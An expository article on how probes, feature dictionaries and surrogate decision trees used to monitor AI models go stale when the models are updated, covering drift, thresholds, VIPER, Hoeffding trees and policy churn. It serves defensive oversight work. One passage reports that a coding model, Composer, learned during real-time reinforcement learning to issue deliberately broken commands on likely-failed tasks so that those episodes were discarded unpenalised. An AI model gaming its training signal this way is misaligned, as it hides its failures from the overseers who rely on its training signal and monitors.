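# Keeping interpretable monitors in step with models that keep learning

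## What a monitor assumes about the model it watches

People who run an AI system often keep a monitor beside it, a simpler procedure that reads the model's inputs, outputs or internal state and raises an alarm when a chosen condition seems to hold. A company that serves a chatbot may want an alarm when a user asks for help with a cyberattack. An engineer with a warehouse robot may want a readable account of when it brakes, and a warning when it departs from that account. Many monitors depend on an explanation, which here means a human-readable account of how the model decides or what it represents.

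An explanation describes a model as it was when the explanation was made. Deployed models rarely stay the same, because their owners train them further, compress them or replace them with a new release. Any such change counts here as an update. The monitor usually isn't changed, and its readings look as confident as before whether or not they are still right. Direct tests of whether monitors still work after updates to language models are recent. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) describes its benchmark as the first systematic one.

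Let $f$ be the model at the time somebody builds the monitor, $g$ the monitor, and $f'$ the model running later. The builder tunes $g$ until it works on $f$. The overseer (whoever is responsible for watching the system) then applies $g$ to $f'$, assuming that whatever $g$ relied on in $f$ is still there in $f'$, in the same form and on the same scale. Duan calls this assumption an implicit contract, but nothing enforces it. If $g$ takes a list of 4,096 numbers as input, it will return a score for any such list, even if the numbers represent something different in $f'$ than they did in $f$.

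### A tree, a probe and a dictionary

A policy is the rule by which an agent picks an action in each situation. In modern systems it is usually a neural network that nobody can read directly. To get a readable copy, an engineer runs the agent, records each situation it meets and the action it takes, and fits a decision tree to the records. The tree tests conditions, such as whether the obstacle is nearer than two metres or the speed is above one metre per second, until it reaches an action. A simple model that copies a complex one in this way is called a surrogate. The overseer can search the tree for branches that end in a forbidden action, or compare the agent's live actions with the tree's and investigate the disagreements. Either way, the overseer learns about the agent only to the extent that the tree still matches it.

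A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one property from a neural network's activations, the long vectors of numbers the network computes while processing an input. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest kind multiplies the activations at each token (a word or piece of a word) by a fixed list of weights and averages the results over the prompt. If this score passes a threshold, the system can intervene instead of answering. If the score falls in an uncertain middle range, the system can send the prompt to a full language model to check. In the paper's tests, the language model had to check fewer than 10% of prompts, and the two together missed fewer attacks than the language model alone. These findings informed the probes that now run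 in Gemini.

A dictionary of features, unlike a probe, doesn't require anyone to choose a property in advance. The usual tool for building one is a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a list of many thousands. People, or another language model, look at the texts on which a direction has its largest weights and write a label for it, such as "medical advice" or "home address". The overseer watches which labelled features are active, or builds a detector from them. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) cites a report by the company Goodfire on putting detectors of this sort into production at Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, to find personal data. An update to the model can spoil both the directions and the labels.

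### Fidelity, thresholds and AUROC

The standard measure for a surrogate is fidelity, which is the share of inputs from a stated distribution for which it gives the same output as the model it copies. A decision tree that picks the same action as the agent in 960 of 1,000 recorded situations has a fidelity of 96%. Fidelity can vary greatly with the distribution. If 50 of those situations are emergencies and all 40 mistakes fall among them, the tree's fidelity in emergencies is 20%.

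Suppose a probe scores five benign prompts at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and four harmful prompts at 5, 7, 8 and 9, and the overseer sets the alarm threshold at 5.5. One of the five benign prompts crosses it, a false-positive rate of 20%, and three of the four harmful prompts do, a true-positive rate of 75%. These two rates at the fixed threshold are the monitor's operating point. AUROC, which uses no threshold, is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores above a random benign one. Of the 20 pairs, 19 are in the right order (the exception is the harmful 5 against the benign 6), so the AUROC is 0.95, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance.

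If every score rises by 2, the AUROC stays at 0.95, but the false-positive rate doubles to 40%. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) study how alarm rates can change even when ranking does not. They set thresholds as a deployer might, so that 1% of known benign prompts set off the alarm. With 1,000 such prompts, the threshold lies near the tenth-highest score, so its position depends on only a handful of prompts.

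### Staleness and its three sources

Staleness is the accuracy that an explanation or monitor loses because the model has changed since somebody made it. If $A(g, f; D)$ is any measure of how well $g$ works on model $f$ over a fixed set of inputs $D$, then

$$\text{staleness} = A(g, f; D) - A(g, f'; D).$$

An overseer rarely sees this quantity. They see a count of errors on live traffic instead, where accuracy can appear to fall because the inputs, the model or the interface changed.

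The inputs a model receives change when its users change. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts fail on long ones. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that its probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign but harmful-sounding prompts in an independent set. *Latent Undertow* (2026) shows that a probe trained on clean text is fragile to ordinary typos, about three altered characters per message.

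The interface is everything other than the weights that affects how the model processes a user's text. It includes the chat template (the fixed markup and system text that software wraps around each message), the model's configuration file and the serving setup. Developers often change the interface and the weights in the same release. In Shire and Kim's study, seven of the 18 numbered pairs of public checkpoints differ in configuration, for example in how the model encodes word positions. The update from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also adds a default block of system text to the prompt.

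New users, fine-tuning, or a new system message can all produce the same rise in a monitor's errors. Suppose a probe's false-positive rate has been 1%, and one week it reaches 3% on live traffic. If a fifth of the traffic now comes from security students, whose harmless questions set off the alarm 11% of the time, the overall rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 11% = 3%. Fine-tuning could have the same effect. If benign scores follow a bell curve, raising them all by 0.45 of a standard deviation puts 3% of them above the old threshold. A new system message in front of every prompt could also raise the scores by that amount without changing the weights.

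A reference set can tell these apart. It is a stored, fixed set of inputs that the overseer passes through every checkpoint, a checkpoint being the saved weights of a model at one point in its training. In the example, the false-positive rates would come out like this:

| What the overseer runs | If the users changed | If the weights changed | If the template changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live traffic, current system | 3% | 3% | 3% |
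| Reference set, old weights, old template | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Reference set, current weights, old template | 1% | 3% | 1% |
| Reference set, old weights, current template | 1% | 1% | 3% |

To isolate the effect of the model, the overseer has to swap only the weights and keep the inputs and template fixed. This requires storing the prompts as the model receives them, including markup. Shire and Kim fed raw text to both models in their first phase, so the format stayed constant. In the second phase they used each release's own template, and for three pairs the text that reached the model changed along with the weights. They do not separate the two effects. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) deliberately varies both factors. It fits probes under one prompt format and applies them unchanged under two others to test whether a new format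 adds to the loss from a new model.

When a monitor reads what the model writes, its verdicts can also change because the model writes different words. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) used weights from the same source and varied only batch size and numerical precision, which affect how a computer rounds its sums. When probes read the prompt, 0.076% of verdicts changed, compared with 2.8% when they read generated text. Nearly all of the increase came from cases where the rounding had led the model to write different words. In those cases 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with 0.12% to 0.15% where the words matched. A reference set for such a monitor should therefore include fixed responses as well as fixed prompts. The problem is greater with agents, because an agent's actions determine which situations it meets next, so retraining it also changes its inputs.

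### What a sample of checks can establish

All of these rates come from finite samples. Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far a sample can mislead. If somebody makes $n$ independent checks, each with a yes-or-no result, the probability that the observed rate $\hat{p}$ misses the true rate $p$ by $\varepsilon$ or more shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows:

$$\Pr\left(|\hat{p} - p| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

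Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving gives $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\ln 40 / (2n)}$. With 1,000 independent checks, we can estimate a rate to within about 4.3 percentage points at 95% confidence. Halving that margin takes four times as many checks, and a margin of one point takes about 18,400.

A margin of 4.3 points may be good enough for fidelity near 96%, but it is nearly useless for a false-positive rate of 1%, since ten alarms in 1,000 would be compatible with a true rate above 5%. Hoeffding's bound is loose here because it holds for every possible rate and does not account for how little the count of a rare event varies from sample to sample. An exact binomial calculation for the same ten alarms gives a range of roughly 0.5% to 1.8%. Both calculations need independent checks drawn from the distribution the overseer cares about. Both also apply only to the model the overseer checked,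 so a thousand checks on $f$ give no guarantee about $f'$.

### Concept drift and forgetting

Research on data streams calls part of this problem concept drift, which *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) defines as a change in the distribution that generates the data. In virtual drift, only the inputs change, as when a spam filter starts to receive more messages in Spanish. In real drift, the relation between inputs and labels changes, as when users start to want a message they used to report as spam.

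The kind of drift an update resembles depends on the monitor. For a tree, the input is a situation and the label is the agent's action. A retrained agent that swerves where it used to brake therefore produces real drift, because the same input now has a different correct label. For a probe that flags harmful prompts, each prompt's correct label stays the same, but the activation vector the probe receives for it changes, and often the relation between activations and labels does too.

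Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old abilities when a model trains on new data. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studies it with data from Bosch, where a model that predicts maintenance needs had to handle 25 product configurations over five years. Training on the newest configuration can reduce accuracy on earlier ones that are still in operation. When a model is monitored, an update may make it forget a behaviour that its explanation still describes, and a monitor refit only on recent data may stop catching cases it used to catch.

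### How deployed models change today

Duan's benchmark covers the small changes reasonably well. It tests quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it needs fewer computing resources to run, and LoRA, which fine-tunes a model with little compute by adding a small low-rank correction to the existing weights. Operators can keep the correction as a separate adapter, merge it into the weights, or train it on top of a quantized model (QLoRA). The fine-tuning updates damaged frozen probes far more often than quantization did.

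Customers can now buy fine-tuning as an off-the-shelf service. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) describes a service that lets customers train models on worked examples, on preferences between answers, or by reinforcement learning (training by reward), with no servers to manage. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines is focusing on customization rather than on beating OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks. The company published the full weights of its model, Inkling, and opened the model for fine-tuning on its own platform. From January 6, 2027, however, OpenAI will no longer let existing customers create new self-serve fine-tuning jobs.

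OpenAI instead replaces the models its customers use. It will shut down GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, and recommends GPT-6.1 Sol in its place. It gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, but may give as little as two weeks for preview models. It advises customers to run representative requests against both models before they switch, and these requests amount to a small reference set. Customers without a special arrangement for continued access have to do this before the shutdown date, because they can't run the old model afterwards.

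Models change fastest when they are trained during deployment. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its coding model Composer on users' reactions. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens of interaction, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the weights, tests the result and deploys it. The model's habits can change during this process. At one stage, Composer learned to issue deliberately broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training process discarded those examples and so never penalised them. An explanation of the model made before that habit appeared would not have included it.

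At that pace, an overseer who wants 1,000 checks on every checkpoint has to run them four or five times a day. A probe on prompts takes little work to check, since the labels on a stored reference set stay valid and only the activations need recomputing. A tree takes only a little more, because the new policy supplies its own answers. A monitor for something in the model's own output, such as deception or sabotage, takes the most work, because somebody has to judge fresh responses each time.

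## Decision trees copied from an agent that is still training

A decision tree fitted to an agent's recorded actions will make some mistakes, and when the tree chooses the actions itself, those mistakes lead to others. Suppose a tree copied from a warehouse robot's agent turns the robot slightly late, leaving it close to a shelf. The original agent never drove that close, so the records contain no example of what to do there, and the tree's next action is little better than a guess.

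The usual remedy is DAGGER (short for dataset aggregation), an algorithm from 2011. The engineer lets the tree choose the actions, usually in a simulator, and looks up what the original agent would have done in every state the tree reaches (a state is the description of the situation that the agent receives). They add these states and actions to the old records, fit a new tree to everything, and repeat. The extra states are useful even for a tree that serves only as a monitor, because they cover situations that the present agent avoids but a retrained agent may enter.

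### VIPER and the cost of a wrong action

DAGGER treats all mistakes alike. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, built an algorithm called VIPER that also takes into account how much a mistake would cost. Many agents learn a Q-function, $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total future reward if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy afterwards. Let $V(s)$ be the value when the agent takes its own chosen action. VIPER gives each state the weight

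$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

which is the loss from the worst available action. If a robot has an obstacle ahead, braking might be worth 10, swerving 8 and driving on −90, so the weight is 100. In an empty aisle the three actions might be worth 10, 9.8 and 9.5, for a weight of 0.5. For agents without a Q-function, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to each action.

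The algorithm runs for a fixed number of rounds:

1. Run a policy for several episodes and record the states it visits. In the first round this is the original agent, and after that it is the latest tree.
2. Label each state with the original agent's action and add it to all the earlier records.
3. Draw a training set from the records, picking states in proportion to $w(s)$. The obstacle state above would turn up 200 times as often as the empty aisle.
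4. Fit a tree to this set with CART, a standard method for growing a tree from fixed data.

After its last round, VIPER keeps the tree that did best in cross-validation. On Atari Pong, with the ball and paddle described by a few numbers instead of pixels, 80 rounds of 10 episodes produced a 769-node tree that matched the original network's perfect score of 21. DAGGER needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAGGER 3,459. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees can still be larger than necessary.

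The weights make the tree good at earning reward, which is different from high fidelity. Bastani and colleagues show the difference with a small example. If an episode lasts 300 steps, one policy agrees with the original agent in 299 of them but earns nothing, because its one mistake is at the only step that matters. Another policy disagrees in 299 steps and earns almost the full reward. The weights also reflect harm only as far as the agent's reward does, which is a problem for an overseer. If the reward has no penalty for driving close to people, VIPER gives those states no extra weight for that danger.

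Bastani and colleagues wanted trees that could replace the network, because it is much easier to prove things about a tree. For a simplified Pong, a solver checked a 31-node tree and found a starting position from which the paddle oscillates and misses the ball. The original network did not have this flaw. The researchers repaired the tree and proved that it never loses. That proof covers only the tree, so it does not apply to a network that keeps running with the tree as its monitor.

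### How fast the policy changes

VIPER takes a trained network and its Q-function as fixed inputs. If training continues, the agent's actions change, so the action labels used to train the tree go out of date. The Q-function also changes, which changes the weights on the training examples, and the agent starts to visit different states. The tree goes out of date sooner when each update changes more of the agent's actions.

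Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how often a single training update changes an agent's preferred action. They studied two game-playing agents, DoubleDQN and R2D2, on 15 Atari games with three training runs each. Both agents keep two copies of their network. Training changes the online copy at every update, while the target copy stays fixed for long periods between refreshes. Just after a refresh, the copies are one update apart, so the researchers compared their preferred actions at those moments on batches of past states from the agent's memory. One update changed the preferred action in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN and 6% for R2D2. When the researchers asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of the inventors of DQN (the method behind DoubleDQN), how many updates it would take to change the action in 10% of states, the median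 guess was 1,000.

Churn continued late in training, when each update still changed the action in about 5% of states even though scores had stopped improving. Over ten million updates, an agent like DQN changes its preferred action about a million times in the average state. It has at most 18 actions, so it must keep returning to ones it preferred before, and we can't estimate how far its policy has moved by multiplying the change from one update by the number of updates. A tree with 96% fidelity might fall to 87% after one update that changes 9% of actions, but the study does not show how far apart two policies are after 1,000 updates.

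Some of these changes matter very little. Churn fell substantially under a training method that widens the gap in value between the best action and the others, which suggests that many changes happen where two actions are almost tied. Churn hardly changed when the researchers gave the agents many redundant actions, so actions with identical effects are not the main explanation. A raw count of disagreements between agent and tree will therefore include many harmless ones. Using VIPER's idea, an overseer can rank each disagreement by $V(s) - Q(s,a)$, where $a$ is the tree's action, and look first at those where the agent estimates a large difference in value.

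Schaul and colleagues tested possible causes of the churn one at a time. Holding the training data fixed did not stop it, nor did giving the network stable targets to learn. Churn fell sharply only when they replaced the deep network's learning with a linear model. They attribute the churn to the noisy updates of reinforcement learning, each of which can affect all states at once in a deep network. A network that learned to classify handwritten digits changed its label for the average image only about ten times during training, so the 9% figure is not a safe estimate for other kinds of training.

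Churn also occurs in other kinds of reinforcement learning. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, found it in PPO, TD3 and SAC, three popular methods that train a separate policy network. PPO limits how far an update may change the policy, but it applies the limit only to states in the current training batch. Elsewhere the policy can move further unnoticed, so a tree may stop matching it in situations the agent has not recently trained on.

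Tang and Berseth's remedy, CHAIN, adds a penalty when an update changes the network's outputs on a second batch of states. It reduced churn and usually improved scores. When the network was four times the normal width, CHAIN raised PPO's final score on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, from about 3,014 to 4,917. On six maze tasks, the version that penalises policy churn raised the average score in five and lowered it slightly in one.

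This seems to conflict with a finding by Schaul and colleagues, who argue that churn helps agents explore. Their agents often did well without deliberate randomness, but often collapsed when the researchers also removed the churn. However, far less churn was enough to keep most of the benefit, as when a separate copy of the network chose the actions and was refreshed only about every 1,000 updates. This would help an overseer, because the acting policy stays fixed between refreshes, which leaves time to update a tree to match it.

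Retraining an agent from scratch is a more drastic update. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* that separate runs can reach similar scores with different behaviour. A tree copied from one run may therefore describe the next run's agent poorly. Their method, QED, trains two estimates of the Q-function and makes the policy more random wherever the two disagree. Across 18 simulated control tasks, it reduced the divergence between runs by up to two orders of magnitude, but learning was somewhat slower. The study compared independent runs, so it doesn't show whether QED also slows churn within a single run.

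### How a Hoeffding tree grows

VIPER fits a new tree from scratch in every round. The alternative is to grow one tree from a stream of examples, using each one once and discarding it. The standard method is the Hoeffding tree, which Pedro Domingos and Geoff Hulten published in 2000. *Extremely Fast Decision Tree* (Manapragada, Webb and Salehi, 2018) reproduces the algorithm before modifying it.

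The tree starts as a single leaf. Each new example passes down through any tests until it reaches a leaf. The leaf keeps a table of how often each value of each attribute has occurred with each class, and it predicts its most common class. In a copy of a policy, the attributes are features of the state and the class is the agent's action.

The algorithm uses these counts to calculate each possible test's information gain, which is the average reduction in entropy the test would produce. Entropy is $-\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, where $p_k$ is the share of examples with class $k$, and it is zero when all the examples have the same class. Suppose a leaf has received 200 examples, and the robot braked in 100 and drove on in 100, so the entropy is 1 bit. The test "is the obstacle nearer than two metres?" would produce two groups of 100, with 90 braking examples in one and 10 in the other. Each group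 has an entropy of 0.469 bits, so the information gain is 0.531 bits. The test "is the speed above one metre per second?" would also produce two groups of 100, but with 80 braking examples in one and 20 in the other, so its gain is 0.278 bits, which is 0.253 less than the distance test's.

That lead could be luck, so the algorithm compares it with the Hoeffding bound:

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{R^2 \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

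Here $n$ is the number of examples the leaf has received, $\delta$ is the chance of error the engineer will accept, and $R$ is the range of the quantity being estimated. For information gain, $R$ is the base-2 logarithm of the number of classes, so it is 1 for two actions. If $X_a$ is the best test and $X_b$ the second best, the leaf splits on $X_a$ when

$$G(X_a) - G(X_b) > \epsilon.$$

With $\delta = 10^{-7}$ and $n = 200$, $\epsilon$ is about 0.201. The lead of 0.253 is larger, so the leaf becomes an inner node that tests distance, with a new empty leaf on each branch.

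Closer contests take much longer. For a lead of 0.05, with $R = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-7}$,

$$n = \frac{\ln(10^7)}{2 \times 0.05^2} = \frac{16.118}{0.005} \approx 3{,}224.$$

Four actions instead of two would quadruple that number, because $R$ would be 2. With all 18 Atari actions, a lead of 0.05 would require about 56,000 examples at that one leaf.

If two tests are equally good, neither may ever take a clear lead. *Hoeffding adaptive splitting trees for data stream classification with concept drift* (Assis, Barddal and Enembreck, 2026) describes the usual solution, a tie threshold $\tau$. Once $\epsilon$ falls below $\tau$, the leaf splits on the best test, however small its lead. A second setting, the grace period, saves computation by letting a leaf try to split only once every fixed number of examples, such as 200.

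Domingos and Hulten also gave a guarantee for the whole tree. If the stream never changes, the probability that their tree disagrees with one built from unlimited data is at most $\delta/p$, where $p$ is the chance that an example stops at a leaf on any given level. Manapragada and colleagues note that this guarantee weakens as the tree gets deeper. They add that the test compares only the top two candidates, so it doesn't control the risk that a third is the best. The guarantee also assumes a stream that never changes, which isn't the case while an agent is training.

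### Does Hoeffding's inequality apply?

Hoeffding's inequality applies to averages of independent, bounded numbers, and fidelity is one such average. Information gain is a nonlinear function of all the counts in a leaf, so the inequality does not strictly apply to it. *Approximating splits for decision trees quickly in sparse data streams* (2026) cites earlier work as showing that the assumptions behind the bound were wrong and that the bound can serve only as a heuristic.

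The main proposed correction uses McDiarmid's inequality, which covers any function of independent examples as long as replacing one example can change the result only slightly. It is usually applied to Gini impurity, $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, which is the chance that two examples drawn at random from the leaf (with replacement) have different classes. Unlike entropy, Gini impurity stays below 1 however many classes there are. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *MIST*, trace how the correction developed. Rutkowski and colleagues showed that replacing one of $n$ examples changes the Gini gain by at most $8/n$. De Rosa and Cesa-Bianchi reduced this to $4/n$ for two classes. Pham and colleagues prove that $4/n$ holds for any number of classes and that no smaller constant would do. For $d$ features with $m$ possible thresholds each, the lead must then exceed

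$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{32 \ln(2dm/\delta)}{n}}.$$

This rule is far stricter than the original. In the robot example, the distance test has a Gini gain of 0.32 and the speed test 0.18. If those proportions held as more examples arrived, then even with only these two tests to compare, the leaf would need about 28,600 examples to split, up from 126 under the original rule.

The objection means that $\delta = 10^{-7}$ is not the real error rate of Hoeffding trees, so an overseer shouldn't quote it as the confidence in a split. The trees may still predict well. Pham and colleagues found that looser rules made their trees much larger but only slightly more accurate, which favours the strict rule when somebody has to read the tree. When the agent is changing quickly, though, 28,600 examples from one leaf may come from many versions of the agent. Both inequalities also require independent examples,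 but consecutive states in a robot's journey are very similar.

### What each kind of tree does when the agent changes

Suppose the robot has braked 10,000 times in the situations covered by a leaf for nearby obstacles, and after an update it swerves in all of them. The original Hoeffding tree never revisits a split or reduces its counts. If the leaf does not split, it will keep predicting "brake" until the robot has swerved more than 10,000 times, and its fidelity there will be zero until then.

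In practice, the tie threshold can help the tree recover. A leaf with only one class does not split, but the first swerve adds a second class. With 10,000 examples $\epsilon$ is about 0.028, so if $\tau$ is 0.05, the leaf can split at its next check on whichever test scores highest. The new leaves start with empty counts and quickly learn to predict "swerve". *Emergent and Unspecified Behaviors in Streaming Decision Trees* (Manapragada, Webb and colleagues, 2020) calls this forgetting amnesia. The paper identifies 13 unspecified design decisions in two streaming trees that affect accuracy, and finds that emptying the counts after a split helps explain why Hoeffding trees cope surprisingly well with sudden change. The predictions recover, but the tree now contains a test that is unrelated to why the robot changed.

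The Extremely Fast Decision Tree can revise its splits after making them. It splits a leaf as soon as the best test is clearly better than no test, without waiting for it to beat the runner-up. It keeps counts at inner nodes as well as leaves, and rechecks each split periodically, by default every 2,000 examples. If another test now leads by more than $\epsilon$, the tree replaces the current test and deletes the branch below it. If having no test would be better, the node becomes a leaf again. In the paper that introduced it, this tree had lower error than the original Hoeffding tree on most datasets. But the counts at an inner node include every example that has passed through it, so a node near the top with a million old examples will respond slowly to a new policy, and when its split does change, most of the tree may be deleted at once.

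The Hoeffding Adaptive Tree replaces branches more cautiously. Each node has a change detector, usually ADWIN, that detects shifts in the node's errors. When the detector fires, the algorithm grows an alternative branch from new examples while the old one keeps making predictions. The alternative replaces the old branch once it has the lower error. In the 2020 experiments, this was the most accurate single tree on streams with concept drift.

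Assis and colleagues discuss trees that use change detectors for a different purpose, to decide when a leaf should split. Single trees of this kind have outperformed single Hoeffding trees. Assis and colleagues propose new trees that combine this trigger with regular checks to work better in ensembles, where many trees vote. An ensemble is less useful to an overseer, who would have to read all of the trees and their votes.

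Change detectors can also discard too much. Pham and colleagues tested adaptive trees on streams where new classes kept arriving but the old ones stayed valid, and they recovered a good deal of accuracy by switching off the detectors. A robot that learns to use a new loading bay but behaves as before everywhere else would present a similar problem.

*Dynamic Model Tree for Interpretable Data Stream Learning* (Haug, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2022) presents a decision tree designed to stay small. Every node, including the inner ones, holds a simple predictive model, such as a weighted sum of the features, that is trained as examples arrive. A leaf splits if two new models would have a lower total loss than its current one. The method prunes the branch below an inner node if a different split at that node, or no split at all, would have a lower loss. If a simpler tree is equally good, the method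 keeps the simpler one. It needs neither Hoeffding's inequality nor a change detector, and in the paper's experiments it used far fewer splits than existing streaming trees. The reader has fewer tests to follow, but has to interpret a set of weights at the end of each path.

### Letting the tree follow the agent

To make any of these trees follow an agent, the engineer trains it on pairs of states and the agent's current actions. For each state the agent visits, the tree predicts the action before training on the pair, and the engineer records whether the prediction was right. This gives a running measure of fidelity on those states with almost no extra computation.

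*Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees* (Liu, Schulte and colleagues, 2018) describes the closest precedent, the Linear Model U-Tree, which copies the agent's Q-values rather than its actions. Each action has its own tree, and each leaf predicts Q-values with a weighted sum of the state's features. As the agent plays, the trees receive its states and Q-values in small batches. The algorithm first adjusts the weights at the leaves. If that doesn't improve a leaf enough, it looks for the split that makes the Q-values on each side most uniform, and the new leaves start with the old leaf's weights.

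Liu and colleagues compared it with other trees on three simple games. Some trees learned from a stored record of the agent's whole training history, and others from 30,000 steps of live play. The table shows each tree's average score over 100 games played by itself. Higher scores are better in all three games.

| Player | Mountain Car | Cart Pole | Flappy Bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | −126 | 176 | 123 |
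| Linear Model U-Tree, live play | −150 | 148 | 103 |
| Linear Model U-Tree, stored history | −155 | 146 | 98 |
| CART, stored history | −157 | 101 | 79 |
| M5 tree with linear leaves, stored history | −179 | 50 | 78 |

The M5 tree had the smallest average error on Mountain Car's Q-values, 0.18 against 0.47 for the Linear Model U-Tree on the same stored history, but it played worse than the U-Tree. Liu and colleagues suggest that M5 fitted the whole history equally, including the poor moves from early in training, while their U-Tree gave more weight to recent examples. FIMT, another streaming method, adapted only to the newest inputs and did even worse on Mountain Car and Cart Pole. A tree that follows an agent therefore has to give old examples less weight at a suitable rate, which presumably depends on how fast the agent is changing.

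The agent in these experiments was already fully trained and stayed fixed, so they don't show that a tree can keep up with training. Even with a fixed agent, the tree's error fluctuated on two of the games before it settled within 30,000 steps. DoubleDQN makes one update every 16 frames, which is every four decisions in the usual Atari set-up, so it would make about 7,500 updates in 30,000 decisions. A leaf that needs 3,224 examples to split couldn't split until the agent had made at least 800 updates, even if every state reached that leaf.

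Most users of streaming trees get each label only once, but an overseer with access to the agent can keep old states and query the current agent about them again. They could store the last 50,000 states, relabel them after each update, and recompute the prediction at every leaf without changing the tests above it. The robot's "brake" leaf would then change to "swerve" immediately. The tests would need to change only when relabeling the leaves no longer restored fidelity. None of these papers uses this combination, but it would avoid both the slow counts and the meaningless splits.

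A tree that follows the agent too closely can hide harmful changes in the agent's behaviour. An overseer who investigates disagreements between the two relies on the tree to represent the old behaviour. If the agent learns a bad behaviour and the tree copies it an hour later, the disagreements stop. It is safer to also keep a frozen copy of the last tree that somebody reviewed.

### Reading a tree that keeps changing

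Even a fixed tree can be hard to read. VIPER's trees had 769 nodes for Pong and 9,757 for a simulated running robot. Anyone can trace the path to a single action, but *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people can't work through a deep tree's calculations themselves. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that earlier work had claimed tree policies were easier to understand but hadn't tested them on people.

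Readers also have to keep relearning a tree that changes. Haug and colleagues argue that a streaming model should stay small and that people should also be able to understand each change to it, including why it split a particular node at a particular time. Their method helps because every split or pruning corresponds to a measured reduction in loss. A log could record the time, the old test, the new test and how much the loss fell.

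A log of changed splits would be a poor guide to changed behaviour. When the Extremely Fast Decision Tree replaces a test near the top, it may rebuild hundreds of nodes that end up predicting almost the same actions as before. A "brake" leaf can also become a "swerve" leaf, which changes the robot's behaviour in an important way without changing any split. A more useful log compares the reviewed tree with the current one on a reference set of states and groups the differences. An entry might read, "Brake became swerve in 412 of 10,000 states, all with an obstacle nearer than two metres." The overseer should confirm each entry against the agent itself, since the tree may have changed where the agent did not. The log can list the changed splits below these entries for anyone who wants the details.

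There seems to be no published test of whether either kind of log helps people oversee an agent, but two papers report related user studies. In *Distal Explanations*, 30 people watched agents play the strategy game StarCraft II and wrote 240 explanations of the agents' behaviour. Most explanations referred to a later action that the present one would make possible, such as training soldiers in order to attack. A changed threshold in a tree doesn't show this kind of link between actions. The paper's method combines a decision tree with a causal model and a prediction of the agent's later action. In a second study, with 90 people, it did better than two other kinds of explanation. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), participants gave feedback to an agent that collects coloured balls and avoids lava on a grid, then judged the updated policy from different kinds of demonstration. An overseer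 could similarly attach to each log entry a short recording of the old and new agents in the same state.

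## Feature rankings and counterfactuals after a classifier is updated

A surrogate tree describes an agent's behaviour in every situation, but people affected by a classifier's decisions usually want an explanation of one decision. An analyst who receives a fraud alert wants to know which details of the payment triggered it. A feature ranking lists those details in order of importance, such as the amount, then the time of day, then the card's country. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what to change. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the inputs that would have altered the decision, such as a credit score 50 points higher. Both kinds of explanation describe the classifier as it was when it made the decision, and the bank may have retrained it since.

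### Old rankings and retrained fraud detectors

Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, tested whether an old fraud detector's feature rankings still fit newer detectors. The study used time-ordered transactions from the public IEEE-CIS fraud dataset, each with 376 features. The original detector trained on the first 354,324 transactions, and the rest formed four test windows of 59,054 each. In every window, more than half of the features had a significantly different distribution from the training period. Two tests found no change in how the features relate to fraud, so this was virtual drift without real drift.

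The detector was an Isolation Forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random. Unusual transactions end up alone after fewer splits, so they get higher anomaly scores. The ExIFFI method ranks the features by following a transaction down each tree. At each split, it gives the feature used for the split more credit if the transaction ends up in a much smaller group.

To test a ranking, Ozechi replaced a transaction's five top-ranked features with their medians from the training period and measured the relative change in the anomaly score. A good ranking should produce a large change. Ozechi calls this change fidelity, but it is an effect size rather than the agreement rate used for trees. The table shows the average change for a detector retrained on the data up to each window.

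| Window | New detector's ranking | Original detector's ranking | Random features | Original as a share of new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.036 | 0.027 | 0.002 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.041 | 0.029 | 0.002 | 72% |
| 3 | 0.039 | 0.030 | 0.002 | 77% |
| 4 | 0.041 | 0.029 | 0.002 | 72% |

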